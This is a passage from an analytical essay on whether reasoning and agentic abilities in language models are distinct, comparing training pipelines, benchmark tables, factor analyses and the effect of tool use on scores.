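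Limits on computing time and money also encourage laboratories to train in separate stages. In Beam's run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but in roughly one training step in five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. If the whole batch has to wait for the slowest agent, mixing agentic tasks with short mathematics problems wastes a great deal of computing time. Reflection avoided the wait by letting attempts continue while the model's weights changed. A team without software that allows this has a good reason to do the short problems first. Chang and colleagues spent about $10,000 a month on maintaining the service that runs their agents' test machines alone. They ended the agentic coding stage when the available computing ran out, after gains of only 1.41 and 2.20 points on its two target tests.

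Budgets also affect the merged designs. Shopee merged the weights of its reasoning model with those of an existing e-commerce model because training long reasoning about e-commerce from scratch was far beyond its means. Separate specialists would also let several teams work in parallel and retrain one domain without changing the others, which is convenient however the abilities are related.

An engineer could therefore train reasoning before agency without believing that agency depends on reasoning. The pipelines do show, however, that a developer does not have to finish building a reasoner before starting on an agent. Beam's agentic expert learned both skills in one run, and Rufus-Air's supervised stage taught both before any reinforcement learning began.

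None of these pipelines belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI did not describe the order or mix of o3's training when it announced the model. Chang and colleagues complain that even developers who publish their models often describe this phase as a system card would, without the details another team would need. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its own model three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. Part of that lead may come from a way of combining reasoning and tool use that nobody outside those companies has described.

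## Whether reasoning and agentic scores come apart across models

Outsiders can compare the leading companies' finished models, though they can't inspect how those models were trained. If reasoning and agency were one ability, tests of each would rank the models alike. If reasoning were a stage before agency, no model would do well on agentic tests and badly on reasoning tests. The comparison covers only the models that companies chose to build.

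### Six models from late 2025

In December 2025, DeepSeek compared V3.2 with five competitors on reasoning and agentic tests. Newer models have since overtaken all six, but the table in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is still a good example. The first two columns below are reasoning tests without tools, and the last two are agentic tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of very hard academic questions, and Tool-Decathlon consists of long tasks with many different software tools.

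| Model | AIME 2025 | HLE | Tool-Decathlon | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95.0% | 37.7% | 36.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 94.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Kimi-K2 Thinking | 94.5% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.1% | 25.1% | 35.2% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 13.7% | 38.6% | 42.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 78.3% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

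A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.94 between the two reasoning tests and 0.77 between the two agentic tests, but only 0.26 to 0.60 between a reasoning test and an agentic one. Without MiniMax M2, which comes last on every test, that range drops to between −0.30 and 0.30. Six models are far too few to estimate a correlation well, but if a single ability determined all the scores, the reasoning and agentic tests should rank the models more similarly.

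The clearest contrast is between Moonshot's Kimi-K2 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi led by 7.5 points on the AIME, a difference of only about two problems, and by a more convincing 10.2 points on HLE. It trailed by 7.1 points on Terminal-Bench and by 21 on Tool-Decathlon, where Claude had the best score of the six models.

Kimi's scores fit OpenAI's ladder, which allows a good reasoner to be a poor agent. Claude's are harder to reconcile with it, because Claude was the best agent on one test and the second-worst reasoner on both reasoning tests. But the ladder requires only that a model reach some level of reasoning before it becomes an agent, not that every gain in agency come with a gain in reasoning, and Claude may well have been above that level. Even MiniMax M2 scored about as well on the AIME as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had on the previous year's exam. All six models were strong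 reasoners by the standards of 2024, when OpenAI drew up its levels, so the table can't show whether agency is possible without reasoning. It does suggest that, among models that already reason well, the better reasoner is often not the better agent.

DeepSeek noticed that redundant self-checking can hurt a reasoning model's performance on agentic tasks. V3.2 often rechecked its work unnecessarily, which made some trajectories too long for its 128,000-token limit, particularly in tasks that used GitHub or a web browser. R1-Zero learned the same habit from mathematics, where it only makes the answer longer.

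DeepSeek's next generation allows a comparison between models whose training differs less. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two models, Pro and Flash, with Flash about a sixth of Pro's size. Given more thinking time, Flash gets results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks. It also matches Pro on several agentic tests but falls behind on the hardest ones. Extra thinking seems to make up for smaller size better on reasoning problems than on difficult agentic tasks.

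### Acting without written reasoning

V3.2 scored only slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified with its written reasoning switched off. Its score stayed between 72 and 74 percent in that setting, in DeepSeek's own software and in two other agent programs. Switching off reasoning lowered its scores more on Terminal-Bench, from 46.4 to 37.1 percent, and on Tool-Decathlon, from 35.2 to 25.6 percent.

Even so, V3.2 without written reasoning outscored Kimi-K2 Thinking with it on all seven agentic tests for which DeepSeek lists both. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 72.1 to 71.3 on SWE-bench Verified, and others are larger, such as 25.6 to 17.6 on Tool-Decathlon.

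This result shows at most that a model can repair software well without writing out a long chain of thought. It isn't the missing case of a capable agent that doesn't reason, because both modes use the same weights. Switching off the visible reasoning doesn't remove what the model learned from reasoning training, just as a chess player with ten seconds per move still benefits from years of slow analysis.

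### How much one general factor explains

Researchers have also looked for common factors in much larger tables of scores, usually with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If reasoning and agency were one ability, the first component would cover both kinds of test and the later ones would be noise.

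The size of the first component depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If $K$ tests, all put on the same scale, have the same correlation $r$ with one another, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. The data covered 96 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. The 12 tests had an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. That is close to the 81 percent expected if every pair of tests correlated at 0.79.

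Other studies also find one large component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed five older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten tests, also from Artificial Analysis, so it is not fully independent of Zhu's study. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used the 39 benchmarks behind its capability index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

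| Study | Models | First component or factor | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | About half | "Borderline significant", no share given |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 79.4% | About 8% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90.0% | 6.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% | None retained |

The shares are not directly comparable. By the formula above, with a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 60 percent of the variance across five tests but only 54 percent across 12. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

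The second component matters more for the ladder of capability stages, because any difference between reasoners and agents would have to appear in that component or a later one. Krakauer's second component has grade-school arithmetic and short programs at one end and harder mathematics and science at the other. Krakauer calls the first group "execution", but neither of its tests involves acting on an environment.

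Epoch AI's second component is much more relevant to whether reasoning and agentic scores diverge. It gives positive weight to tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". The five lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini. OpenAI trained o4-mini jointly on reasoning and tool use, so joint training doesn't guarantee that a model will be relatively stronger on agentic tests.

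A version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 from June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1, ranks second on the Claude end of the component. This is the closest these studies come to showing agentic ability developing before reasoning. However, the component measures how a model's scores differ from what its general capability would predict. The early Claude was better at agentic tasks than its overall level suggested, which doesn't make it a strong agent or a weak reasoner. GPT-4o wasn't a reasoning model either, yet it is at the opposite end, so the component may reflect differences between the two companies' models more than a difference between reasoning and agentic ability.

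Zhu tested the separation more formally, using 12 tests. Four of them stand in for paid professional work, including Terminal-Bench and two simulations of customer service. Under a rule set in advance, a second component counted only if it explained more of the variance than 95 percent of those found in random data, which meant about 13 percent. The second component explained 8 percent, so the work tests did not form a separate factor. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, but those factors were strongly correlated. A plain average of the other 11 tests accounted for 77 percent of the variance in a work test that Zhu had left out, and using the three factors raised this to 81 percent.

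A general factor therefore predicts most, but not all, of a model's agentic score. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) offers similar evidence for agents that carry out scientific tasks. In its best statistical model, the choice of language model, represented by measures of knowledge and reasoning, accounted for 45.2 percent of the explained variance. The environment and the scope of the task accounted for another 32.5 percent.

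### Why scores can rise together

Later models usually have more computation, better data and more refined training, so they do better on almost everything. Scores on different tests can therefore correlate across models because of release date. Similarly, shoe size correlates well with vocabulary among children aged four to twelve, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on nearly any test.

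Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu adjusted every test for date, the factor's share of the variance the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with an interval from −5 to 33 points. Zhu also cites an earlier study by Ryan Kearns, who adjusted for model size instead and found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In both studies, much of the agreement between tests remains after adjustment, but some of it reflects scale and general progress.

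Much of the remaining correlation could arise because developers train their models in similar ways. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce about the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

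Joint training makes it harder to tell from benchmark scores whether reasoning and agentic ability are separate. A company that trains a model on mathematics problems and software repair tasks in one reinforcement learning run will raise both scores, even if practice on one does nothing for the other. A high correlation between the two scores across such models is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same ability.

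Correlations don't show whether reasoning comes before agency either, because they are the same in both directions. They would also be high if the two were successive stages. A correlation across all models can also hide the few capable agents with weak reasoning that would be evidence against such stages. The number of factors a study finds depends on which tests it includes. *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies have found conflicting numbers of factors partly because their tests don't cover a wide enough range of abilities. Krakauer's five tests couldn't have revealed a factor for agency, since none of them is agentic.

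Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent once reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence that reasoning training made models' profiles less alike.

### The leading models in November 2026

The same comparison is less clear for current models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, that model, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 65 on an index of nine tests, the highest of any model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above its predecessor, which puts it at about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

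The two leaders change places between reasoning and agentic tests:

| Test | What it measures | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| CritPt v2 | Physics reasoning | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a command line | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| AA-Robotics | Understanding, planning and acting in the physical world | GPT-6.2 Astra (79 to 75) |

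This nearly reverses the pattern of 2025, when Claude models were relatively stronger at agentic tasks and OpenAI's at mathematics. But the older pattern still appears in other tests. Epoch AI rates models separately on mathematics and software engineering, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the results for the models that came just before these. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer versions on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering.

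Which company seems to have the better agent depends on whether the agent is repairing software or running experiments. Even models from one company can differ in this way. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 made a large gain on a test of remote freelance work, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still did better on two other tests of professional tasks. If a model can so easily lead on one agentic skill and trail on another, "agents" may be too broad a category for a single level, whatever its relation to reasoning.

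Models are also nearing the maximum score on reasoning tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a tier that helped define Epoch AI's second component. With scores that high, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. Agentic tests still leave room for improvement. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent, more than double Fable 5's 24.7 percent, according to Anthropic's results as listed by Vellum, an AI software company.

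GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent in mathematics and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but this gap does not show that its reasoning is ahead of its agency. The two percentages are not on the same scale, because each depends on how hard the test was made. A harder set of mathematics problems would have produced a lower score.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the institute's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This fits the separate-stages view, which holds that a strong reasoner can still fall short as an agent. Comparing these models can't show whether a weak reasoner can be a strong agent, because none of the leading ones is a weak reasoner.

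### What a score with tools measures

All these comparisons assume that each test belongs to one ability or the other. Humanity's Last Exam shows how tools undermine that assumption. DeepSeek lists scores for the same six models with and without a search tool:

| Model | Without tools | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 37.7% | 45.8% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 26.3% | 35.2% | 8.9 |
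| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 |
| Kimi-K2 Thinking | 23.9% | 44.9% | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | 32.0% | 18.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 12.5% | 31.8% | 19.3 |

V3.2's 25.1 percent without tools is a natural measure of OpenAI's level 2, but its 40.8 percent with tools fits neither level 2 nor level 3 well. With tools, the model combined reasoning with agency in a modest sense, since it had to choose queries, read the results and decide what to look for next. But its searches only gathered information, and an exam question is much shorter than level 3 work.

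Subtracting one score from the other doesn't isolate agentic ability. Some of the 15.7 points probably come from facts the model didn't know but could look up. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides its 1,000-question version of the exam evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions, and search should help most with the knowledge questions. A model that reasons better may also get more out of the same search results. OpenAI's AIME score for o4-mini with Python has the same problem.

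A model's gain from search also doesn't predict how well it will do with other tools. Kimi gained the most from search, rising from fourth place to second, but it was next to last on Tool-Decathlon. Finding information and operating a range of software seem to be quite different skills, even though both count as tool use.

The software around the model also affects agentic scores. On BrowseComp, V3.2 scored 51.4 percent when it had to stop at its length limit, and 67.6 percent when a program cleared the record of earlier tool calls as the limit approached so that the model could keep searching. GPT-5 scored 54.9 percent, so which model scores higher depends on whether V3.2 runs with that program.

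"With tools" can also mean many things. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists web search, page retrieval, code execution and a method for condensing the context, with a limit of 3 million tokens. With these, the model's score rose from 56.8 to 64.7 percent. Answers to a public exam can leak onto the web, in which case a score with tools would partly measure whether the model could look them up. To limit this, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong after confirming that it came from such a site.

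Publishing each model's scores with and without tools would avoid some of this confusion. Profile-based frameworks could then record the two scores separately. But a ladder has to assign the search-assisted score to one level, and that choice could affect whether reasoning appears to come before agency.
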